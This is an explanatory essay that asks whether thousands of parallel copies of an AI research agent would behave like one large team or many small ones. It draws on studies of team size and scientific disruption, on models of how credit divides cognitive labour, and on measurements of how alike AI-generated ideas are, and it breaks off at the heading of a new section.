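# Would many parallel AI research copies behave like one large team or many small ones?

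## What do studies of team size show, and why ask the question of AI copies?

An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights once, at great expense. A company can then load the same weights onto as many machines as it can pay for and run thousands of copies, or running instances, of the model at the same time. An agent is a copy that works in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and chooses its next step.

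AI agents now do some research tasks well enough that it matters how many of them are working. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI systems went from about 20% success on this test in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The Decoder reports that in one of three futures Anthropic has sketched, people still set the direction of the work, and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

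Such figures do not show how the extra labour is organised. "A thousand researchers" can mean one team of a thousand or two hundred teams of five. A well-known study of human scientists and inventors links small teams with new directions and large teams with the development of existing ones. A laboratory with a thousand copies could quickly arrange them either way, because it would not need to hire anyone or find office space. But the copies resemble each other far more than any thousand people do, so it is unclear whether two hundred groups of them would behave like two hundred small teams or one large one.

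### The team-size finding

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. According to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, these were 44 million articles with over 600 million citations, 5 million patents, and 16 million projects on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code.

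Software has no reference lists, so in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, an early version of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) counted one project as citing another when a core member of the first had copied code from the second while working on the first. This left only 26,900 projects in the network, so the software result rests on far less data than the headline total suggests. For patents, they used the citations that applicants supply and dropped those that patent examiners add, reasoning that examiners list competing technologies and not the sources of the invention. With examiners' citations, the relation between team size and disruption ran the other way.

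The score itself comes from Funk and Owen-Smith, who proposed it in 2017. It rests on what later authors do with a work's sources. If they cite the work and ignore what it built on, the work has taken over as the starting point, and the score treats it as disruptive. If they cite it together with its predecessors, it has added to a line of research that continues, and the score treats it as consolidating. The formula is

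D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later works that cite the focal work but none of its references, B the number that cite both the focal work and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal work. D runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive).

Suppose a paper P cites one older paper, Q, and three later papers appear. One cites only P, one cites both, and one cites only Q, so D = (1 − 1) / 3 = 0. If the second paper had cited only P, D would be (2 − 0) / 3, or about 0.67. If all three had cited both P and Q, D would be −1.

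Citation counts don't capture this distinction. Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Bak and colleagues' paper on self-organised criticality introduced a new kind of model, and most papers that cite it cite none of its references. Davis and colleagues' paper on Bose-Einstein condensation reported an experiment that confirmed an old prediction and brought a Nobel Prize. Papers that cite it nearly always cite the earlier work too.

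As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software, according to the 2017 version. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. About two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared each scientist's papers only with others by the same scientist, so it isn't only due to different sorts of people choosing different team sizes. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences, while the database indexed only journals. AI research is one of these fields, so the evidence is weakest for the field where the question about copies first arises.

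The percentages also make the effect look larger than it is. The curves behind them plot percentile ranks, and most raw scores are very close to zero, so a small change in D can move a paper past many others. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, estimated the effect on 108,322 papers using 60 statistical models they judged equally defensible. Larger teams scored significantly lower in 58 of the 60, but even the largest estimate was less than 2% of a standard deviation per added member. By the average estimate, a team of seven scores about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a scientist in the top tenth for disruption and the median scientist is 30% of a standard deviation.

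Researchers dispute whether the score measures disruption. A long reference list lowers D mechanically, because it gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, and larger teams write longer lists. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) deleted references at random until teams of every size had lists of similar length, and the advantage shifted from small teams to large ones. The result also depends on how long citations are counted. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports a faint advantage for larger teams over a five-year window, but Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the small-team advantage returns at ten years or more. Team size may also not be the cause, since nobody assigned these scientists to teams at random. Leibel and Bornmann point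 out that small teams may be more common where institutions support risky work.

James Evans, a sociologist and coauthor of the 2019 study, told the University of Chicago that funders should act like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", most of which will fail. In the study, he and his coauthors recommend a mix of team sizes, since large teams develop what small ones begin, and Owen-Smith made the same point to The Scientist. Evans's advice means more grants, laboratories and administration for a public funder, but for a company that runs copies of a model, it means changing how the software passes messages.

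### Three meanings of "large"

Wu and colleagues measured the number of people on one project, counting a paper's authors, a patent's inventors, or the core contributors to a piece of software. "Large" can also refer to the number of people in a field, who work on the same kind of problem whether or not they ever meet, or to the number of people who share all their results, including drafts and failures, as soon as they have them.

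In human research, project size and the sharing of results usually go together, because members of a project see each other's results daily while the rest of the field waits for publication. A study that counts authors therefore partly measures sharing as well as size. With AI copies, the two can vary independently, because a program can add every agent's output to a common file and give that file to all the others. The table below shows three ways of arranging a thousand copies in a single field.

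| Arrangement | Copies per project | Copies in the field | Who has access to results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project; a manager agent hands out tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | The manager has all of them, each worker only its own |
| Two hundred teams that release finished papers | 5 | 1,000 | Team members at once, everyone else on release |
| A thousand solo agents with a common log | 1 | 1,000 | Everyone, at once |

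Measured by number of authors, the solo agents are the smallest possible teams, the kind that scored highest on disruption in the 2019 study. But each works from the same results as the other 999, so they are hardly disconnected in Evans's sense. The managed project has an enormous head count, though each worker may know nothing of what the others have found. The laboratory could also spread its copies over fifty fields, with twenty in each, and then each field would be small as well.

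In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) sort AI groups along similar lines. In a flat team, a few agents vote or debate. In a hierarchy, a "principal investigator" agent splits up a problem and combines the answers. In a scientific ecosystem, separate groups exchange only finished outputs and may pursue competing goals. Two hundred teams of five are an ecosystem in this sense, as long as they do not read each other's working notes.

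Anyone who claims that "more copies" will widen or narrow research therefore has to say whether project size, sharing, or field size is growing. The team-size studies are evidence about project size. They apply to sharing only to the extent that sharing helps make large human teams cautious, and they were not designed to measure field size.

### What copies share, and what can set them apart

Separate human teams differ before anyone organises them, because their members went to different schools, read different papers and remember different failures. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they start with the same knowledge, gaps and leanings, such as which method to try first on a given kind of problem. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that agreement among many agents may provide little independent evidence when they share a model, training data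 and systematic errors.

Four things can nevertheless make copies behave differently.

Sampling is the easiest way to make copies differ. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. Two copies with identical inputs can therefore write different texts, and an early difference can grow as each continues from its own words. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Singer and Garzino Demo compare this to local search, because a less probable token may lead a copy away from a common misconception it was stuck on. But the draws still come from one distribution, so an idea to which the model gives almost no probability will seldom appear, no matter how many copies are running.

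Instructions change the distribution itself. A laboratory can tell one agent to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist, or assign each a separate research question. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that such roles can lead copies to approach a problem differently, and so provide much of the benefit of a mixed group without a second model. They also concede that a model told to criticise its own work draws on the same training that produced it. If the training data had a gap about some chemical interaction, author and critic will generally share it. Both claims can be true, since a role may lead a copy to use knowledge it would otherwise have left unused but cannot give it knowledge it never had. Their argument rests on models and histories of human inquiry, so experiments are still needed to show how much variety roles add in practice.

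A copy's context is everything it can read when it produces the next token, including its instructions, the papers it has opened, the code it has written and the results of its experiments. It is the closest thing a copy has to a human researcher's experience. Two copies that start out the same but run different experiments will be working from different evidence after some hours. A shared log reduces this difference by giving every copy the same history.

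Fine-tuning makes the deepest change because it alters the weights through further training on chosen data. Two models fine-tuned on different material are, strictly speaking, no longer copies of each other, though they still have most of their training in common. Singer and Garzino Demo expect the least correlated errors from agents that differ more radically, in their original training data or network architecture.

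### Counting ideas

To compare such arrangements one needs a number for variety. Counting distinct ideas is a poor choice, because a pool in which 99 agents pursue one direction and a single agent another would count the same as a pool split evenly in two. Ecologists met this problem with species in a forest, and Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, brought their solution to machine learning. It starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a population is spread over its categories. If a share p₁ of the agents works on the first direction, p₂ on the second and so on, the entropy is

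H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The effective number of ideas is the exponential of the entropy, e^H. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) gives the plain reading of such numbers: a population with an effective number of h is as diverse as one made up of h equally common species.

Suppose six of nine agents choose one research direction, two choose a second and one chooses a third. The shares are 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, and the entropy is (0.667 × 0.405) + (0.222 × 1.504) + (0.111 × 2.197), or about 0.85. The effective number of directions is the exponential of 0.85, or about 2.3, which is lower than the simple count of three. If each agent had chosen a different direction, the entropy would be ln 9 and the effective number exactly 9.

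If the laboratory doubles its agents and their preferences stay the same, twelve, four and two work on the three directions. The shares are unchanged, so the effective number stays at 2.3, as it would with nine thousand agents. If the laboratory instead keeps its nine agents and moves two of the six in the crowded direction, each to a new direction of its own, the effective number rises to about 4.2.

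The calculation treats any two directions as either the same or entirely different, but real research ideas usually overlap in part. The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng allows for partial similarity by applying the same formula to a table of pairwise similarities, taking the entropy over its eigenvalues. Two ideas rated half alike then count as about 1.75 ideas. The score depends on who or what rates the similarity. It also does not measure whether ideas are good, and nine worthless directions would still score 9 if they were entirely different, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

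## Which causes of the team-size pattern would apply to copies of one model?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why small teams of people open new directions more often than large ones. Some depend on human traits, such as losing ideas while others are talking or worrying about one's job. Copies of a model would show the same pattern only if its cause also operates among copies. Seven causes are worth checking, and each leads to a prediction that could be tested with copies.

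### Waiting for a turn

Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared real groups with the same number of people working alone. The experimenters pooled the ideas of those who worked alone and counted duplicates once. In 18 experiments, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

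To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments. In the last one, 60 psychology students, in groups of four, had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Groups that sat around a table averaged 56 ideas, and groups whose members worked alone in separate rooms averaged 106. In a third condition, students sat in separate rooms and could not hear each other, but lights showed them when someone else was speaking, and they could talk only when all the lights were off. This rule alone cut the average to 46. Groups that followed the same rule but could hear each other averaged 38, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When the researchers kept the lights but told students to ignore them, the average was 103. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap between those who had to wait and those who did not is very large.

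Diehl and Stroebe also tested two rival explanations: that people make less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what, and that they fear criticism. Both had some effect, but most of the gap remained. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory and stop developing new ones while they wait to speak.

Copies don't have to wait, because each can write to its own file. Even if a program makes them take turns in one conversation, it stores their text, so they forget nothing while they wait. If waiting is what matters, copies that take turns without seeing each other's text should produce as many different ideas in the same number of words as copies that run separately. If a gap appears only when they can read each other's text, the earlier ideas must be influencing the later ones. We can learn little about that kind of influence from the German experiment,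 because hearing the others made no significant difference there.

Brainstorming also differs from research. The experiments counted ideas from 15 minutes of talk, and most measures of the ideas' quality gave no consistent result. At most, the experiments explain why large teams have fewer ideas per person, not why later authors treat large teams' papers as additions to older work.

A large group of copies still has to coordinate, and the main burden for copies is reading. The number of pairs of members rises from 10 in a team of five to 499,500 in a team of a thousand. If each of a thousand agents sends a manager a 500-word report, the manager has to read half a million words before it can decide anything. Shorter reports leave things out, so a manager that can read only a fixed amount should miss more of the unusual findings as the number of agents grows. But *MACC* (2026), a paper on how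 to organise scientific exploration by many agents, argues that without a way to share intermediate results, agents will repeat each other's work.

### Who sets the direction

Large teams tend to be more hierarchical than small ones, so an apparent effect of size could be an effect of hierarchy. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) tried to separate the two. It used 89,575 author contribution statements from papers in four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Authors who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research counted as leaders, and those who only collected data, ran analyses or commented counted as support. A paper's L-ratio is the share of its authors who were leaders. Xu and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate this ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Its estimates correlated with the declared ratios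 at 0.66, so the estimate for any one paper is rough.

Teams with a higher ratio more often combined topics that rarely appear together, and their papers scored as more disruptive. The same person did more disruptive work on a flatter team, even after controlling for team size and differences in career age. The control for career age matters here because copies have no seniority. The result suggests that the division of roles has an effect whether or not the leaders are older. The measure of unusual topic combinations does not use citations, so it avoids the disputes about the disruption score.

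Xu and colleagues nevertheless say the causality is unclear. The result may also depend on the definition of leadership. According to *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of research teams in East Asia, different definitions have led to opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation. Xu and colleagues used a broad definition that counts management and coordination as well as conceiving the research.

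Copies form a hierarchy as soon as one agent hands out tasks and the others carry them out. One manager with 999 workers has an L-ratio (share of leaders) of 0.001. Two hundred teams of five with one leader each have a ratio of 0.2, and a laboratory could raise that to 1 by rewriting the copies' instructions. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest reorganising tasks in human teams, because this is easier than hiring or dismissing people.

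Letting more members shape the project may help a team of copies less than a human team. A second human leader brings the judgement of someone with a different education, while a second copy adds only another sample from the same distribution. An experiment could fix the model, the number of copies and the computing budget, and vary only how many copies may propose research questions. If hierarchy narrows human research because it leaves the support staff's different knowledge unused, extra leaders among the copies should add almost nothing to the effective number of ideas. If the cause is instead that a single decision binds everyone, extra leaders should help to the extent that random sampling makes copies decide differently.

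### What failure costs

Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams may be more sensitive to the risk of failure because they need a steady stream of funding and success, while small groups have less to lose. They did not measure caution directly, but one of their results is relevant. Among articles from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones and much less disruptive than unfunded work in the same journals and years.

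Funded small teams were no bolder than large ones, which suggests that being small is not enough to make a team bold. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: reviewers are conservative, applicants write what they expect reviewers to like, and teams stick to the plan they promised. But the agencies may have picked safer projects to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that answering to a funder makes people cautious.

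A copy has no salary or reputation to lose, and a company can replace an agent that fails. But someone still pays for the computing time and decides which projects continue. If that decision depends on visible progress every week, risky projects will lose their budgets to safer ones. Training could also make the model cautious before any project begins. A developer who rewards a model only for solving problems with known answers may end up with a model that prefers problems it is likely to solve, and every copy would share that preference, whatever the size of its group.

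An experimenter could test whether caution comes from the consequences of failure by varying group size and, independently, the rule for continuing a project. One rule would reward the average result of a group's attempts, and the other would reward only the best result. If caution does come from the consequences of failure, the choice of projects should change with the rule but not with group size.

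### Recent and popular sources

Wu and colleagues also found that the larger the team, the newer and more popular its references, as measured by their average age and citation counts. They argue that ignorance of the older literature can't explain this, because a team with more people, spread over more areas, must know at least as much of it. Other scientists take longer to notice the work of small teams. On an index of delayed recognition, papers with one or two authors score on average four times as high as papers with ten.

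Part of the link between popular references and low disruption scores is mechanical, as it is with long reference lists. Citing famous sources raises R, the number of later papers that cite a work's references but not the work itself. Two equally original papers could each be cited by ten later papers that don't cite their references and five that do. The one with obscure references and an R of 5 would score (10 − 5) / 20, or 0.25, while the one with famous references and an R of 985 would score (10 − 5) / 1,000, or 0.005.

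A group could end up favouring sources its members would have looked beyond when working alone if it keeps only what most of them recognise. Suppose each of five people independently thinks of a famous paper with probability 0.9 and of an obscure one with probability 0.1. If the team uses a source only when at least three of them mention it, it uses the famous paper 99% of the time and the obscure one less than 1%. If one mention is enough, the obscure paper's chance rises to 41%, or 93% in a team of 25. So a large group can search either more widely or less widely than one person, depending on how it combines suggestions. The citation data do not show which rule human teams follow.

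The same arithmetic holds for copies to the extent that their suggestions are independent. Copies may also lean towards popular work even when working alone, because a famous paper appears many times in the training data and an obscure one perhaps only once. To test this, an experimenter could have groups of one, five and fifty copies write proposals on the same questions, and record the age and popularity of their sources. If the leaning comes from training alone, group size will make no difference. If the procedure for choosing sources matters, their popularity should rise with group size under a majority rule and fall when one copy's suggestion is enough to include a source.

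### The burden of knowledge

People often work in teams because none of them knows enough to do the work alone. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, points out that everyone is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. Inventors can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, but specialists need partners. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

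Jones looked for the same pattern in US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents. To compare fields, Jones counted the patents that each patent cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. In fields where this tree of earlier work was larger, inventors specialised more and worked in larger teams, but they were no older at their first patent.

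Most of this burden does not apply to copies of one model. Jones contrasts human knowledge with physical goods, which one owner can easily transfer to another. A model's weights are also easy to transfer, so each new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, across many fields. Adding four copies to a project therefore adds labour but no expertise.

A single copy's knowledge of many fields could favour new combinations of ideas. Wu and colleagues found that the tendency to draw on unusual combinations of journals rises with team size up to eight to ten members, then falls, and is lower in the largest teams than among solo authors. They conclude that combinations of distant ideas are more likely to reach print when a few people each have experience of both ideas than when many people hold them separately. But specialisation also helps make people differ. A chemist and an economist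 approach a problem with different methods partly because neither has had time to learn the other's, and copies of one model start without that difference.

The burden of knowledge can return when copies need knowledge newer than their training. Each copy has to read recent and unpublished results, and only so many fit in its context. Dividing a project among specialised copies should therefore be more useful in fields with a large body of earlier work only if much of that work appeared after training.

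### Credit for being first

Scientists compete for credit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that hiring, promotion and grants depend on it. Some philosophers think this competition has the useful side effect of spreading researchers across rival approaches.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist uses it. If only model-building would have worked, they never find the structure, although each chose sensibly.

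Kitcher expresses this in a formula. Let p₁ be the chance that the better method succeeds with unlimited effort and p₂ the same for the other method, and suppose that at most one of them can succeed. With n workers, a method's chance of success is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to added workers. If there are N workers altogether, the chance that one of the two methods succeeds is highest when the number on the better method is

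n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 workers, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the community has a 50% chance of success if everyone uses the better method. The best division puts 53 workers on that method and 47 on the other, which raises the chance to 79.5%.

Now suppose that the workers want only to win a prize, and that everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to get it. A worker's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crowding makes a method less attractive. Workers switch until nobody gains by moving, which happens when about Np₁ / (p₁ + p₂) of them use the better method. In the example, 63 workers use the better method and 37 use the other, and the community's chance of success is 79.2%, almost the best it can achieve. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a related argument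 for the rule that only the first discoverer gets credit. He holds that the rule works especially well where a second success adds little to the first, which he thinks is typical of science.

Competition for credit does not always spread people well across methods. Kitcher shows that a large community can get stuck on one method when methods yield little until enough people work on them. Consider an example with 1,000 workers, the same p₁ and p₂, and methods that start slowly and need 100 workers to reach their full chance of success. If everyone uses the better method, each worker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning the prize. A worker who switches alone has about a 1 in 11,000 chance, so nobody switches. If six switch together, each has about a 1 in 1,900 chance, slightly better than staying. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

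Other work describes further costs of competing for credit. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines how the priority rule can fall short of its potential. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, predict from a model of scientific competition that the most promising projects attract the most entrants and therefore get the most hurried work. According to a brief on this research from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, such races do lower quality. The priority rule also discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, according to *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). However, Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, show in a model that even credit that unfairly favors certain questions or people can raise a community's total output.

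Copies of one model resemble the first group of chemists. They will tend to prefer the same method unless differences in sampling or context lead them to different ones. Human communities have some protection against this even without prizes, because people can be stubborn. Kitcher mentions Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion long after most chemists had abandoned it, and Alexander du Toit, who kept arguing for continental drift when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible.

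A laboratory could give agents credit for success, for example by dividing a score among all those that chose the successful method. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that large numbers of research agents will need ways to price contributions and share resources. But credit may not spread identical copies across different methods. In Kitcher's model, workers move one at a time, and each knows which methods the others are using. If a thousand copies all learn that a method is short of workers and draw the same conclusion, they will all move to it. For credit to spread them out, the copies would have to choose in sequence, or each would have to choose at random with the right odds, such as 63 to 37.

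Direct assignment is simpler, because a company has the kind of complete control over its copies that Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" having over the scientific workforce. The company can use a directed start, which gives each copy a different research direction at the outset. It can also order some copies to repeat the experiments of others, and move a copy to another method by giving it a new instruction. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions can help divide human scientists among methods too, but warns that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice.

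Kitcher's monarch, however, also judges the merits of theories without error. A company has to estimate how promising each direction is. If it gets those estimates from the model, directions that the model underrates may get no agents.

### Which problems attract large teams

The pattern could also arise without any effect of team size, because different problems attract teams of different sizes. Running a particle accelerator takes hundreds of people, but one person may be enough to question the theory behind the experiment. The amount of earlier work in a field could also produce the pattern. In the patents Jones studied, fields with more earlier work had larger teams, and new papers in such fields probably also have more to consolidate.

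Wu and colleagues tried to remove such differences. Across all the scientists in this analysis, each additional team member is associated with a disruption score 0.00027 lower. Among papers by the same scientist, the difference is 0.00018. To control for topic as well, they used software to turn each title and abstract into 100 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and added these to the analysis of two million papers. This reduced the difference to 0.00017, or 63% of the original effect. The pattern also persisted when they excluded review articles, which often have a single author, and when they analyzed only review articles.

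We can't conclude that team size causes 63% of the effect, because comparing scientists with themselves removes differences between people but not between their projects. A physicist may join forty colleagues for a planned measurement and write alone about a speculative idea in the same field, and the software could classify the two abstracts as very similar. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls may miss such detailed differences. They also report that information about the kind of science improved their model's fit tenfold, so a paper's score depends heavily on its subject.

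The advice to run copies in small teams assumes that team size has an effect of its own and that copies share the cause of that effect. The citation data establish neither. If selection explains everything that remains of the pattern, a company that split a thousand copies into two hundred teams of five, and left them on the same problems, would get no more new directions than before. It would have to change the problems. If selection explains none of it, team size has a real effect on people, but that effect might come from careers or from waiting to speak, which copies don't share.

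### What to expect from copies

Waiting, hierarchy, caution and reliance on popular work may make large human teams less bold, so a large group of copies without them should be bolder than a human team of the same size. Specialised education and competition for credit help keep small human teams different from each other, so two hundred small groups of copies should be more alike than two hundred small human teams. Both effects would make large and small groups of copies differ less than large and small human teams do.

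| Cause | Presence in copies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting and coordination | No loss from waiting; reading still has a cost | Copies that take turns without seeing each other's text have as many different ideas as separate copies |
| Hierarchy | Present when one agent assigns the work | More agents with a say in the questions raise the effective number of ideas only as far as sampling makes copies differ |
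| Caution | No careers, but evaluation or training can recreate it | Preference for safe projects depends on how the laboratory rewards results, not on group size |
| Popular sources | Probably present from training; group rules can strengthen or weaken it | Popularity of sources rises with group size under a majority rule and falls when one mention is enough |
| Burden of knowledge | Mostly absent, and with it the variety that specialists bring | Specialised copies help more in deeper fields only if much of the knowledge is newer than the training |
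| Credit | Absent unless the laboratory builds it in | A shared prize spreads copies that choose in sequence, but not copies that all choose at once |
| Selection | Absent if group size is random; returns if managers match it to the task | If selection explains the human pattern, random groups of different sizes open equally many new directions |

A laboratory can give the same problem to randomly formed groups of copies of different sizes, with the same total computing budget for each group. Nobody has run this experiment on scientists. Records of how companies already use agents would be much weaker evidence, because managers may assign large groups to big engineering jobs and single agents to open questions. The experimenter cannot wait ten years for citations, and would have to compare the proposals and results directly. How much leaders or a shared prize could add in such an experiment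 depends on how much separate copies differ before anyone organises them.

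## Do separate copies of one model come up with the same ideas?

Copies that never communicate can still differ in what they read, the instructions they get and the results of random sampling. Several groups of researchers have collected AI answers and research proposals to see how much variety these differences produce. Copies that all answer the same prompt repeat each other a great deal. When each copy starts from different papers, the ideas are more varied, but they are still more alike than the papers human researchers publish.

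### AI ideas and human papers in the same areas

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with human papers from the same research areas. They defined an area as a group of papers that cite much of the same earlier work, giving less weight to references cited throughout the field. This produced 155 areas in 12 fields, including lithium-ion batteries and pancreatic cancer. From each area, they drew sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025, gave an AI agent each set's titles and abstracts, and asked it for a new research idea.

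They ran five models (four fairly small open ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) in each of five agent frameworks, which are programs that control what the model does at each step. The simplest framework just asked for an idea. The others had the model criticise and revise its idea, develop it in stages, simulate a discussion between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", or hold a tournament between competing hypotheses. All but the simplest could also search for other papers that were already available when the five starting papers came out.

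To measure variety, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The breadth of a pool of ideas is the average, over all pairs of ideas i and j in the same area, of

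distance = 1 − cosine similarity(i, j)

The human comparison pool had one starting paper, drawn at random, for each AI idea, to make the two pools the same size.

The AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554 and the human papers 0.599, a gap of 7.5%. The AI ideas were closer together than the human papers with every model and framework, and in every field except mathematics. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models, had the widest gap, at 0.518 against 0.585 for its matched human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, and ideas from two different frameworks 0.572, so changing either one closed less than half of the gap.

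These agents were not quite identical copies, because two agents with the same model and framework hardly ever read the same starting papers. The papers in effect gave each agent its own starting direction. Tang and Yang made 232,800 runs across 11,520 sets of starting papers and 25 combinations of model and framework, an average of less than one run per set and combination. A laboratory that launched a thousand agents with one prompt and one reading list should expect more overlap.

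The AI ideas also stayed close to what the agents had read. Their average distance from the centre of the agents' five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Ideas from the simplest framework, which could not search for more papers, were closest, at 0.265. The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human paper can cite one of the five in passing and be about something else.

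Of the AI ideas, 10.5% had a research question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. Proposals that keep the question and change the method seem more like consolidating work than disruptive work. But it is hard to tell whether 10.5% is low without the same count for human papers.

Tang and Yang also estimated how often other researchers would cite the ideas, using the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The AI ideas scored 0.387 and the later human papers 0.492. This is weak evidence because the same method predicts a human paper's own citations poorly, with a correlation of 0.155.

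### What a 7.5% gap means

Very different numbers of ideas can produce about the same 7.5% gap in average distance, so the gap doesn't measure how many fewer ideas the agents had. If the agents had only 13 ideas in an area, all equally common and each as far from the others as two human papers are, and repeated them word for word, two ideas picked at random would be identical one time in 13. The average distance would then be 0.599 × 12/13, or about 0.553. If instead every idea were different, but each pair were 7.5% closer than a pair of human papers, the average would be 0.554. The effective number of ideas is 13 in the first case and could be over a thousand in the second.

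The large sample makes it very unlikely that the gap is due to chance, but part of it may have causes other than a lack of ideas. Each proposal draws on five papers, and a blend of five papers tends to lie nearer the middle of an area than a single paper does. The agents also wrote their proposals in a fixed format, and a model's writing style may make different ideas look more alike.

### Many answers to one prompt

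In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing identical copies. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as writing a motto or a product description, and had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times. The prompt and settings stayed the same, so only random sampling could make a model's answers to a request differ. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

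Answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from copies of one model, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length. To measure this effect, they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

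This accounts for much, but not all, of the overlap. Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61% of the pairs they measured still scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, which avoids the problem with average distances. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models asked for a metaphor about time, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of ideas was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the effective number over all 12 was about 3.3.

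The answers also included rarer comparisons, such as a glacier or a calligrapher, but 26 of the 37 that appeared never occurred in an answer that gave a single metaphor. A model may therefore be able to produce an unusual idea as the fifth item on a list but almost never choose it when it has to pick one. Parallel agents usually do have to pick one, because each needs a project to work on.

The repetition seen with metaphors and mottos also occurs in AI research, even though evidence there can rule out the first idea that comes to mind. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-30B, an open model, 128 times how to train a small language model faster, using the same prompt and starting code each time. Of the 128 ideas, 51 were either to swap one standard normalisation step for another or to average the model's weights over the course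 of training.

### Duplicates among thousands of research ideas

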